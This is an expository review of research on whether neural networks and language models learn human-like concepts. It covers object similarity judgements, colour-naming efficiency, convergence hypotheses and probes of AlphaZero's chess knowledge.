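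Even closely matched dimensions differed in what they included. People's animal dimension covered animals consistently, but the network's was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. The network may have learned something closer to "looks like a picture of an animal", although the study doesn't establish that. People and the network also often made the same odd-one-out choice for different reasons, so agreement on the task did not show that they used the same concepts.

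### Comparing the relations between concepts

Two systems can also share individual concepts but organise them differently. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a model groups specific concepts under the same general ones as people do. The method starts from an existing human hierarchy in which, for example, oak and maple come under tree. It then adds up the probabilities the model gives to specific answers to get a probability for each general category. If the model's uncertainty disappears at the general level, its confusions follow the human hierarchy.

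Entropy, −Σp log p, measures the model's uncertainty. It is zero when the model is certain and grows as the model spreads its probability over more answers. The *abstraction match* is the entropy at the specific level minus the entropy at the general level. Suppose a classifier gives 60 percent to oak and 20 percent each to maple and willow. Its entropy is 1.37 bits, which falls to zero at the level of "tree", so the match is 1.37. If it gives the same percentages to an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, the match is zero, because each belongs to a different general category. If it gives 60 percent to shark and 20 percent each to whale and dolphin, the entropy falls only to 0.97, because the hierarchy puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. The match is then 0.40.

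The shark example shows that a poor match isn't always the model's fault. Sharks and whales look alike in small photographs, and a person sorting the pictures by eye might also group them together. Boggust and colleagues found a clearer fault in the hierarchy of CIFAR-100, the image collection they used. It splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups because each general category must have exactly five members.

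The method was applied to a small classifier that was right on 67.7 percent of the test images. In nearly half of all cases, the classifier settled on one specific answer or one general category. These cases contained only 18 percent of its mistakes, so most mistakes were not confusions between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree. In about half of its mistakes, the classifier gave weight to at least four unrelated concepts. The category "people" fitted much better, and accounted for 74 percent of the classifier's uncertainty about babies, boys, girls, men and women.

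A related measure, *concept co-confusion*, finds pairs of concepts that a model often splits its probability between. Researchers who applied it to older language models expected the pairing of journalist and photographer but were surprised by that of lawyer and painter, which they suspected came from the training text. A probe for either profession would not have revealed the pairing.

The method works only where people have written down a suitable hierarchy. It also uses the model's answers as a stand-in for its internal concepts, so it can measure little when the model is confidently right. For example, a classifier that recognised elephants only by their grey skin could give the correct label a probability of nearly 100 percent for every elephant in the test set. It would look perfectly aligned unless the test also included other grey things, such as rocks.

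## Do networks converge on human categories as they improve?

Some researchers expect the mismatch between human and model concepts to shrink as networks improve. If they are right, a capable enough network would categorize the world much as people do, and probes for human concepts would succeed because the network uses those concepts. This idea has two main versions, one based on an argument about how the world is structured and the other on comparisons between trained networks.

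### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in the 2021 post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He proposed that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. He also proposed that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, arrive at roughly the same summaries of that information, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use.

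When a lorry carries a thousand apples, its fuel use depends only on their total weight. If X is the list of individual weights, f(X) the total and Y the fuel used, then P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), so someone who knows the total learns nothing more about fuel use from the list. Any learner that has to predict fuel use, whether a driver or a neural network, has a reason to keep the total and drop the rest. Wentworth argues in a short summary, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work the way it does.

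If the hypothesis is true, AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would be much simpler. Models would reliably learn the concepts people use to express their intentions, and the remaining task would be to find those concepts inside the models.

The argument is weakest in its step from a shared world to shared summaries, because what a learner keeps depends on what it has to predict. Someone choosing an apple to eat, for example, needs the weight of each apple, not the total. Similarly, the Othello networks seemed to group together boards with the same legal moves. But they are weak evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis, because they had one narrow task and the hypothesis concerns learners that reason about the world more generally.

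A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries exist, from the "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural set of them. Only the unique version would guarantee that a model's concepts are ours, and competing schools of thought in science seem to be evidence against it. The commenter was still optimistic, because a model that learned many useful abstractions might learn ours among them.

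Wentworth's long-term goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in any environment, which would allow a direct test of the hypothesis. The evidence below is less direct because it comes from comparing learners with each other.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive. The main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text.

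*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) summarises the theoretical argument. It concerns an idealised network that learns to tell things that occur together from things that don't. The similarity it assigns to a pair a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Suppose dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes, leads in 4 percent, and both together in 3 percent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.4 percent. The actual rate is 7.5 times higher than that, and the natural logarithm of 7.5 is about 2.0, so the network would treat dogs and leads as closely related. A network trained on pictures and another trained on text would learn the same similarities if the same things occurred together in both, but this is only roughly true. For example, most photographs of a kitchen show the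 floor, but few written descriptions mention it.

There is a good deal of evidence for some convergence. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of separately trained networks. One found that networks that handled new data well resembled each other more than networks that had only memorised their training data. Others found that networks with different designs or training methods were often similar in some layers but not in others.

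Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a more demanding test by Schnaus and others, who matched vision models to language models using only the pattern of similarities within each model, without any examples of which picture goes with which word. On a standard collection of images in ten categories, this method chose the right label 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The two patterns therefore have a lot in common, but not enough to identify every category.

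*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the evidence from what models represent to how they use those representations. For each word, it finds the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly matched between vision and language models after a single rotation. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the activations for part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. That model changed its answer about which object was there. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the transferred direction affected the model's behaviour.

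Critics mostly dispute how far the convergence goes and what causes it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* concludes that language models align with vision models only partly, and mostly through scale. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 0.154 for alignment. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on the text that accompanied 940 million web images, scored 0.184. Both scores are low, since 1 would mean complete agreement on the usual measures. The smaller network's higher score suggests that training data and method can matter more than size.

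Ramidi and Scharp accept that different networks share a structure but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the algorithms that researchers use, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions in which people live. People take photographs at human scale, of things that interest them, and they write about the same things. If the world itself causes convergence, a network trained on protein sequences should also develop concepts that people would recognise, but there is much less reason to expect this if human data cause it.

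Agreement between two networks is also only indirect evidence about people, since two networks could agree with each other and both differ from us.

### Did better image models become more human?

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested whether better image models agree more with people. They ran the THINGS photographs through many existing networks and measured how often each network picked the same odd one out as a person. The human choices came from an earlier release of the data, with 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people. They compared these scores with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph.

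The correlation between the two scores was only 0.099, though both should have risen together if networks became more human as they improved. Agreement with people also showed no relationship to the number of parameters. Results were similar on two smaller sets of judgements, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

A network's training objective and data affected its score much more than its architecture did. Scores were similar across architectures trained with the same objective, but varied considerably when the same architecture was trained with different objectives. The best networks had learned from captioned images or from collections larger and more varied than ImageNet. After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to human choices, these networks matched people on 60 to 61.5 percent of trios, still short of the roughly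 64 percent reached by a statistical model of the human choices. Results differed little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers suspected that more data alone would not close the gap.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 representations predicted people's choices as they learned new tasks from feedback. All but one did better than chance, and large model size was one of the factors associated with better predictions. The paper's results were similar to those from two of four sets of similarity judgements, but had a strong negative relationship with a measure of which parts of an image matter to people. Whether a network becomes more human can therefore depend on the measure, so it remains unclear whether scale helps in general.

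### Broad classes and fine distinctions

An image classifier has to distinguish lizards from lemons, but it gains little from also representing lizards as more like fish than like lemons. This could explain why more accurate classifiers do not always match human similarity judgements more closely. A later study tested this idea directly.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Some trios showed three different categories, which required judging broad relationships. Others showed three members of one category, which required fine distinctions. The rest showed two members of one category and one of another, which tested the boundary between them. Five people judged each trio, so the researchers could estimate how much people agree,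 as had been done for THINGS.

The table gives that estimate and the range of scores for several networks, before and after the retraining described below. Guessing would score 33 percent.

| Type of trio | Agreement between people | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad relationships | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine distinctions | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
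| Category boundaries | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Before retraining, the networks did best on category boundaries. Those trained to classify images scored at least 82 percent on boundaries, but one of them scored 36.1 percent on broad relationships, hardly better than guessing. That network told categories apart very well but did not organise them as people do. On fine distinctions, most networks scored between 46 and 58 percent, and only one came close to the level of agreement between people.

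The problem persisted in two larger, more general models that handle both text and images, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did about as well as the better image networks, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the retrained ones.

For the retraining, the researchers first took an image network that had learned from captioned pictures and fitted a linear transformation so that its similarities reproduced human choices in THINGS, including how uncertain people were. This raised its accuracy on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 percent. They then used this network as a "teacher" to judge 10 million new trios of ImageNet photographs. Collecting that many judgements from people would have been very expensive, so most of the training signal came from this model of human judgement.

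Finally, they adjusted the other networks to give the same probabilities as the teacher. For each trio, the training minimised

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for each of the three possible answers and q is the network's. If the teacher gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network gives one third to each, the sum is about 0.46. It falls to zero when the two agree. An extra penalty kept the network's weights close to their original values, so that it would not lose what it had already learned.

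The biggest gains were on broad relationships. One network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. The networks' uncertainty also came to match people's hesitation more closely. On broad trios, the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

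On those trios, the retrained networks also scored higher than the agreement between people. The networks were compared with the majority, which is more predictable than any one person, so their higher scores don't mean they are more humanlike than people.

The retraining improved the networks' scores on similarity tests. In 32 of 40 comparisons, it also made them better at learning new categories from a single labelled example of each. Broad human categories therefore seem useful to image networks. But the networks needed additional training on human judgements to learn them, which counts against the idea that ordinary improvement in image recognition is enough to produce them.

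Networks may also become more human-like without training on human judgements. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, trained a network on thousands of small tasks, each of which it had to work out from a few examples, such as picking out pictures of small animals. Its image representations predicted human choices in THINGS better than those of the four image networks it built on, and did better in all but one comparison on Levels. A network trained on the same tasks without having to work them out from examples usually did worse.

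This gives some support to Wentworth, because learners that must handle many tasks may benefit more from keeping general-purpose summaries. But human categories could still have influenced the results, since the researchers generated the tasks by applying a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with human-written text. The gains also shrank in most comparisons when the tasks came from lower-level features, such as textures and repeated patterns. Demircan and colleagues say that a large discrepancy between networks and people remains.

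### Which language models organise words as people do?

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 openly available language models with people. The researchers asked each model roughly 35,000 questions of the form "which of these two is more similar to this one?" about 128 of the THINGS objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". From the answers they built a map for each model in which similar objects lie close together. They rotated, scaled and shifted each map to fit the human map as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

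Larger models agreed more with people, with a correlation of 0.45 between agreement and number of parameters. But larger models also tend to differ in other ways, and the number of parameters was no longer a significant predictor in an analysis of all the characteristics together. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests. The width of some internal layers also mattered. Training on images as well as text predicted slightly lower agreement, though few of the models had it.

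Because the study compared existing models rather than training new ones, it can't establish what caused the differences. The effect of instruction tuning may also partly reflect how the models were tested. A model that is better at answering questions will give less erratic answers, so its map will look more human even if its underlying concepts have not changed.

Models that scored higher on a broad test of reasoning and knowledge tended to agree more with people (correlation 0.74). Yet some openly available models with much lower scores agreed with people more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did. FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did notably well. Much of how people organise everyday objects can apparently be learned from simple patterns in how they use words.

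The models matched people better on inanimate things, such as furniture and containers, than on animals and food. They also did better on objects that people consider typical of their category, and worse on words with several meanings. Some of the mismatch on ambiguous words may not reflect a difference in concepts. The people saw photographs, which show whether a bat is the animal or the sports equipment, but the models saw only words.

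The result about typical objects leaves open whether models grade category membership as people do. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. A model could classify both as birds without representing that difference, or it could represent the difference and still place the penguin slightly differently than people do. Testing this would require comparing how people and models rank the members of each category.

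### From overall similarity to a particular concept

Even strong overall agreement is weak evidence that a model shares any particular concept. If 20 of the 1,854 THINGS objects were connected with royalty, such as crowns and thrones, only about one in 3,000 possible trios would contain two or more of them. A network that got all of those trios wrong would lose about 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, too little to notice.

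Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found that a network's overall agreement with human choices can hide poor agreement on particular concepts. They used a statistical model of the human choices to sort trios of objects by the concept that made two of them similar, then scored the networks on each concept separately. The networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on royal and sports-related objects, especially if they had learned only from ImageNet. The ranking of networks also changed between concepts. Networks trained on captioned images were among the best overall, but before any fitting to human choices they were among the worst on vehicles.

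A single score also hides how context changes people's judgements. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. The cart picture resembles the canoe picture because both show vehicles, and the dog picture because both show animals. When people also saw a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe as the odd one out, whereas a network that did not take the deer into account chose the dog.

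To capture this, the researchers let the context change how much each feature counts. They calculated the similarity of two pictures as xᵀA_c y, where x and y are the networks' lists of numbers for the pictures after a fitted transformation, and A_c is the table of weights for context c. Suppose each picture has one score for animals and one for vehicles, so that the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1). With both weights set to 1, the cart is as similar to the dog as to the canoe. If the deer doubles the weight on animals and halves the weight on vehicles, the cart's similarity is 2 to the dog and 0.5 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out.

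The researchers fitted this method to about a million trios and tested it on about 126,000 more. For networks already retrained on human judgements as described above, allowing for context raised accuracy by a further eight or nine percentage points, to between 67 and 69 percent. The evidence is limited because only one person judged each original display, and because the trios were built from a different task, in which people picked the two pictures most like a central one. Still, the gain suggests that part of the remaining mismatch comes from comparing people, who adjust their categories to the situation, with networks whose similarities are fixed.

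Like probes, these comparisons cover only concepts that people have already named. THINGS consists of objects with common English names, and the rotation between language and vision models matches directions for words and labelled classes. Convergence on such items is evidence that models acquire many of our concepts, but not that those are the only concepts they have.

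## Do models divide colours the way human languages do?

The objects in the THINGS photographs mostly fall into separate kinds, since nothing lies halfway between a dog and a car. Colours shade into one another without gaps, and languages differ in how many colour words they have and where each word stops applying. Russian, for example, has separate words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*). But languages don't divide colours at random, so researchers can compare a model's colour categories with those of English, with those of a hundred other languages, and with the many possible divisions that no language uses.

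### How people name colours

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages gain colour words in a fixed order. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) gives the order as dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then the other basic colours.

Most later work uses the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. The chips form a grid whose columns differ in hue and rows in lightness, and each chip has the strongest saturation available for its position. Researchers use the answers to estimate how likely a speaker of each language is to use a given word for a given chip. A separate study collected names for the same chips from speakers of American English.

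Researchers measure how different two colour chips look by their distance in CIELAB, a coordinate system with axes for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. For nearby colours, this distance roughly matches the difference people see.

Speakers of one language can disagree a lot about colour names, and averaging over them can hide this. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that speakers of Hadzane, a language of Tanzania, on average named only about half of 23 coloured tiles. "Don't know" was the most common answer, and most tiles received many different names. But when a speaker used the same word for several tiles, those tiles all fell within a single category familiar from other languages 74 percent of the time. Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, objects that the tiles also varied in saturation, which affects naming, and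 that this could explain the results without universal categories.

### Colour words as compression

Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest why languages divide colours in different ways but stay within limits. A speaker has a colour in mind and picks a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. More words make the guess more accurate but are harder to learn and use. An efficient language is as accurate as possible for its level of complexity.

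The mathematics starts with the speaker's uncertainty. People can't pin down a shade exactly, so the speaker's meaning M is a spread of probability over the chips, centred on the one the speaker sees. Zaslavsky and colleagues make it fall off with distance in CIELAB, so that a chip 8 units away gets about 61 percent as much probability as the target, and one 24 units away about 1 percent. W is the word and U is the colour itself. The complexity of a naming system is I(M;W), the number of bits that the word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the colour. An efficient system minimises

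I(M;W) − βI(W;U),

where β, which is at least 1, sets how much an extra bit of accuracy is worth. Zaslavsky and colleagues take this formula from an existing theory of compression called the information bottleneck.

Suppose there are only four chips, a pair of similar reds and a pair of similar blues, all equally likely. Each meaning puts a probability of 0.7 on its own chip and 0.3 on the other chip of the pair. Before hearing a word, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the four chips it is.

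If one word covers the two red chips and another covers the two blue chips, each word takes 1 bit to encode. A listener who hears "red" gives each red chip a probability of 0.5, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the word conveys 1 bit. If each word instead covers one red chip and one blue chip, it still takes 1 bit to encode, but the listener gives the four chips probabilities of 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15. That leaves 1.88 bits of uncertainty, so the word conveys only about 0.12 bits.

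The table compares these systems with two others, taking β as 1.1. A lower total is better.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words that follow the pairs | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Two words that cross the pairs | 1 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| A word for each chip | 2 | 1.12 | 0.77 |

Giving every chip its own word doubles the complexity but adds only 0.12 bits of accuracy, because the speaker's meaning already blurs the two chips in a pair. Of these four systems, the one with separate words is best only when β exceeds about 8.4.

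Zaslavsky and colleagues plotted real languages by complexity and accuracy and found that all of them lay close to the theoretical limit, with best-fitting values of β only slightly above 1. To test whether other sensible systems would do as well, they made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting its categories sideways along the hue columns of the grid, so that each category kept its shape but covered different colours. In 93 percent of languages, the real system did better than every altered version.

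This test also shows that efficiency depends on perception. If colours formed a perfectly even ring, shifting every boundary by the same amount would change neither complexity nor accuracy, so efficiency could not determine where the boundaries should fall. Some positions are more efficient than others only because the chips are unevenly spaced in human colour space and people need to talk about some colours more than others.

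How often people need to refer to each colour is hard to measure. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it from the naming data, which risks circularity, though they tested the estimate on languages they had left out. They also assumed that these needs are the same everywhere, but communities may differ in which colours they talk about. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) considers this as a possible source of variation.

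The theory also does not determine how complex a language should be. A single word for all colours and a separate word for every shade are both efficient in this sense, but real languages fall within a narrow range near the simple end.

### Networks that develop their own colour words

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, tested whether the same pattern would appear without human speakers. They trained two networks, a speaker and a listener, to play a game. The speaker received the CIELAB coordinates of a target chip and sent one of 1,024 meaningless symbols. The listener received the symbol and two chips, and had to choose the target. Neither network received any human language, and success in the game was the only training signal.

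The speaker had 1,024 symbols for 330 chips, so it could have given every chip its own symbol, for a complexity of up to 8.4 bits. In 60 successful runs, the complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits. The naming systems were about as close to the theoretical limit as human languages are, and on the same short stretch of the curve, where β is between 1 and 1.14. The networks tended to develop more complex systems when the two chips could be more alike.

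The networks' naming systems stayed simple even when more complex ones would have worked better. In the hardest version of the game, systems that Chaabouni and colleagues built with a standard clustering method could achieve perfect success, but needed at least 5.39 bits of complexity. The best pair of networks was right 95.45 percent of the time with 2.50 bits. The researchers counted a run as successful only if it reached 95 percent. This cutoff may have excluded some very simple systems, but it can't explain why complex ones were missing.

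They traced the simplicity to the use of discrete symbols. Letting the speaker send a blend of symbols during training, instead of a single one, makes learning easier, but the more blending they allowed, the more complex the resulting systems became. With the most blending, the systems were also clearly less efficient. Giving the speaker a larger network made the systems simpler, but only when the symbols were discrete. This is causal evidence that communicating through discrete words can produce efficient categories without human brains or human text.

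The researchers gave the networks colours as CIELAB coordinates, which come from a model of human vision and encode which colours people find similar. They also used these coordinates to decide how far apart the two chips in each round had to be. The result therefore isn't evidence that the networks arrived at human colour perception by themselves.

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues also obtained nearly optimal systems in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), using a different game in which the listener saw only the word and had to reconstruct the colour. However, two systems with similar complexity and accuracy can still have different category boundaries. Chaabouni and colleagues found that the networks' categories differed partly from human ones, though both tended to be convex, meaning that if two shades share a name, so do the shades between them.

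How a language passes between generations may account for some of the difference. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) combined communication with repeated learning, in which each new network learns from the output of an earlier one. Together, the two processes produced colour-naming systems that were both efficient and similar to human ones, which neither did as clearly alone.

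### What language models learn from text

Unlike these networks, language models have read enormous amounts of human writing about colour. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding*, tested older models that had learned from text alone, such as Google's BERT. For 18 common colour words, the study compared the similarities between the models' activations with the similarities between the CIELAB positions of the chips that people give those names.

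The best layer of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human colour space when colour words appeared in ordinary sentences. The simpler FastText reached 0.23, and counts of which words occur near each other gave 0.11 to 0.17. This modest agreement shows that text carries some information about how colours look. Larger versions of BERT generally matched human colour space more closely than smaller ones.

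Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases matched human colour space less closely, perhaps because "red" in "Red Army" doesn't describe a shade. Warm colours such as red and yellow matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest a link to earlier findings that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours, which are more often the colours of objects than of backgrounds.

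Their second test gave much higher scores, but it is weaker evidence. They fitted a linear map from the models' activations to CIELAB coordinates and scored it by the share of variation it explained, minus the share explained when they shuffled the coordinates. BERT scored 0.76 and the simple baselines between 0.70 and 0.72. But they represented each chip by averaging the activations for the words that 51 people had used to name it, weighted by how many had used each word. A linear map could recover that mix of names from almost any 18 distinct lists of numbers, even random ones, and the mix reveals much of the chip's colour. The high scores may therefore mostly reflect the human naming data.

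Later researchers could ask the models directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), OpenAI's GPT models judged the similarity of pairs of colours, and their answers recovered the colour wheel, on which purple joins red to blue. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) reports that, in the same research, several models could also reproduce both English and Russian colour naming from web colour codes. A model can thus reproduce two human ways of dividing blue, depending on the language.

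Imel and Zaslavsky gave 39 models a stricter test, presenting the 330 chips one at a time and asking each model to choose among 14 English colour words. Most models received each chip as sRGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen mixes to make the colour. Many models produced no coherent categories, and even some with around 15 billion parameters did poorly. Larger, instruction-tuned models did better. Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to the English categories, though no model matched them exactly.

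A few models drew colour categories closer to those of another human language than to those of English. Olmo 2 32B, for example, produced a system like that of Mayoruna, a language in the World Color Survey. A model that scores low for English may therefore be drawing coarser distinctions that some people also make.

When the researchers gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates instead of sRGB values, the categories became noisier and matched English less well. Distances in CIELAB are closer to the differences people perceive, so a model that grouped colours by the distances between the input numbers should have done better with it. A likely explanation is that the models' training data contained many sRGB values next to colour names and few CIELAB ones.

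Models that process images show a similar dependence on language. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five such models on 957 colour samples. Some models used mostly basic terms, and others added modifiers such as "light" and "dark". For a strip of different blues, one model answered "blue" throughout, although people have many distinct names for them. Changing a model's language component changed how it named colours, independently of how it processed the image. The study also tested nine languages and found a severe imbalance in favour of English and Chinese, which it attributes to training data.

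Evidence from other languages is still limited, partly because it's difficult to collect. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses one set of names from a controlled study, such as "dark green", and another of freer descriptions, such as "the swan". The second set does not include the language of each name, which can be hard to infer because many names are only a few word fragments long and some, such as "beige", belong to several languages.

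### Passing made-up words down a chain

A model that names colours as English speakers do may only be repeating what it has read. To look for something more general, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an earlier experiment with people, in which a participant learned made-up words for some of 330 colour chips and then named them all. The next participant learned from a sample of those answers, and so on for 13 generations. The 20 chains of participants began with random pairings of words and colours, and their naming systems became more regular and more like those of real languages.

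No learner in such experiments sees the whole system, so each must fill the gaps with its own expectations. Over many generations, those expectations shape the result. If the learners are ideal Bayesian reasoners who share expectations, the chain eventually reflects those expectations alone, whatever the starting point. People and language models meet these conditions only roughly.

In the version for models, the prompt did not mention colour. It listed sets of three numbers called "features", each labelled with a word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu", and gave six examples for each word. The model then labelled all the chips, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation.

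The four large models that Imel and Zaslavsky tested moved towards efficient systems of colour categories, mostly within about four generations. Gemini 2.0's systems covered the same range of complexity as those of human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler ones. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted Gemini's final categories along the hue columns, as Zaslavsky and colleagues had done with real languages, the categories became less efficient and less like human ones.

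The simpler systems may result from difficulty with the task rather than a different way of dividing colour. With 14 words, a model had to keep track of 84 examples, and only Gemini sometimes recalled them reliably. Four smaller models did worse, and in 19 of their 20 chains every chip ended up with the same word.

Imel and Zaslavsky also ran the 14-word version with a simple program that gave each chip the label of the nearest example by sRGB values. Gemini's systems were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, while those of the other large models resembled human languages less. Gemini therefore did more than group similar numbers. If it recognised the numbers as colours, it could have drawn on what it had learned about colour words in training. Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini was not merely mimicking its training data, but they leave open where its preference for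 efficient systems came from.

They began to address this problem with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini received the circles as images and divided them into increasingly compact groups over the generations. This suggests a general tendency towards orderly categories, though the experiment was small and did not test whether people would divide the circles the same way.

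### Copying, perception or efficiency?

Each of these results could have up to three causes. A model may copy human naming from its training data. Its representation of colour may share the structure of human colour perception, so that it treats the same colours as similar. Or the need to describe many colours with few words may lead people and models to the same categories. The table shows how well the main experiments distinguish these explanations.

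| Experiment | Human text in training? | Source of information about colour | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | No | CIELAB coordinates | Efficient naming can arise without copying |
| Abdou and colleagues | Yes | Text alone | Text carries some of the structure of perception |
| Imel and Zaslavsky, English words | Yes | sRGB values or images | Some models match English, perhaps by copying |
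| Imel and Zaslavsky, made-up words | Yes | sRGB values and prior training | The match extends beyond English words |

In language models, copying is hard to separate from shared perception because the people who wrote the training text could see. A model that copies their use of colour words also picks up part of the structure of their vision. Something similar seems to happen in people blind from birth. Abdou and colleagues cite research in which they showed a striking understanding of which colours are alike.

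Networks that learn from images without text avoid this problem. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes a network trained only to recognise objects. The researchers retrained its last layer to match colours to a set of examples and looked for the borders where its choices changed. They found colour categories even though no colour words were involved. This supports an explanation based on perception, but people had still chosen the photographs and the object labels. The researchers also concede that such a network is a less convincing stand-in for adult human vision than an animal or an infant is.

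The strongest causal evidence for the efficiency explanation comes from the networks of Chaabouni and colleagues, where changing the communication channel changed the categories. That finding may not apply to language models, which learn colour words from people whose languages are already efficient. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, a 2026 review, reports that colour terms from language models lie near the same limit of efficiency as human ones, but copying an efficient language would produce the same result.

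To separate the two explanations, researchers could invent a colour space for an imaginary animal that easily distinguishes two shades people confuse, and confuses two that people distinguish. They could then run the chain of made-up words with prompts that give the model enough examples to learn which colours the animal sees as similar. The result would point to a general pressure for efficiency if the model's categories shifted to fit the animal's vision, and to copying if they still matched human categories.

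## Did AlphaZero learn chess concepts that grandmasters lacked?

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, never saw a human game, so it cannot have copied human categories as a language model might. It also plays better than any person, so it is a natural place to look for concepts that people lack. One group of researchers searched it for familiar chess concepts, and a second group, with several of the same members, searched it for unfamiliar ones.

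### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and the few positions before it, and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. The search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs to explore possible continuations, mostly those that look promising. It evaluates the positions it reaches with the network.

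AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first moves are random too. The program plays against itself, simulating 800 continuations before each move, and the network learns to predict which moves the search favoured and who won. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually a little better than the network's first guesses, which gives the network better moves to learn from. As the network improves, so does the search. Nobody tells the program that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that an exposed king is a problem.

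### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether such ideas appeared in the network anyway. To score positions for each concept, they took many of their scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with hand-written formulas for qualities such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They sampled positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activations of each layer, at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

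Each of these concepts can be computed from the position itself, so the network cannot add information about them, only rearrange it so that a weighted sum can extract it. To check that training had done this, the researchers also probed the raw input and a network with random weights, and tried to predict random labels.

Probes could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe in the middle layers explained more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Probes could also read whether the player to move could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent was threatening to checkmate on the next move. To detect the checkmate threat, the network has to look ahead slightly without help from the search.

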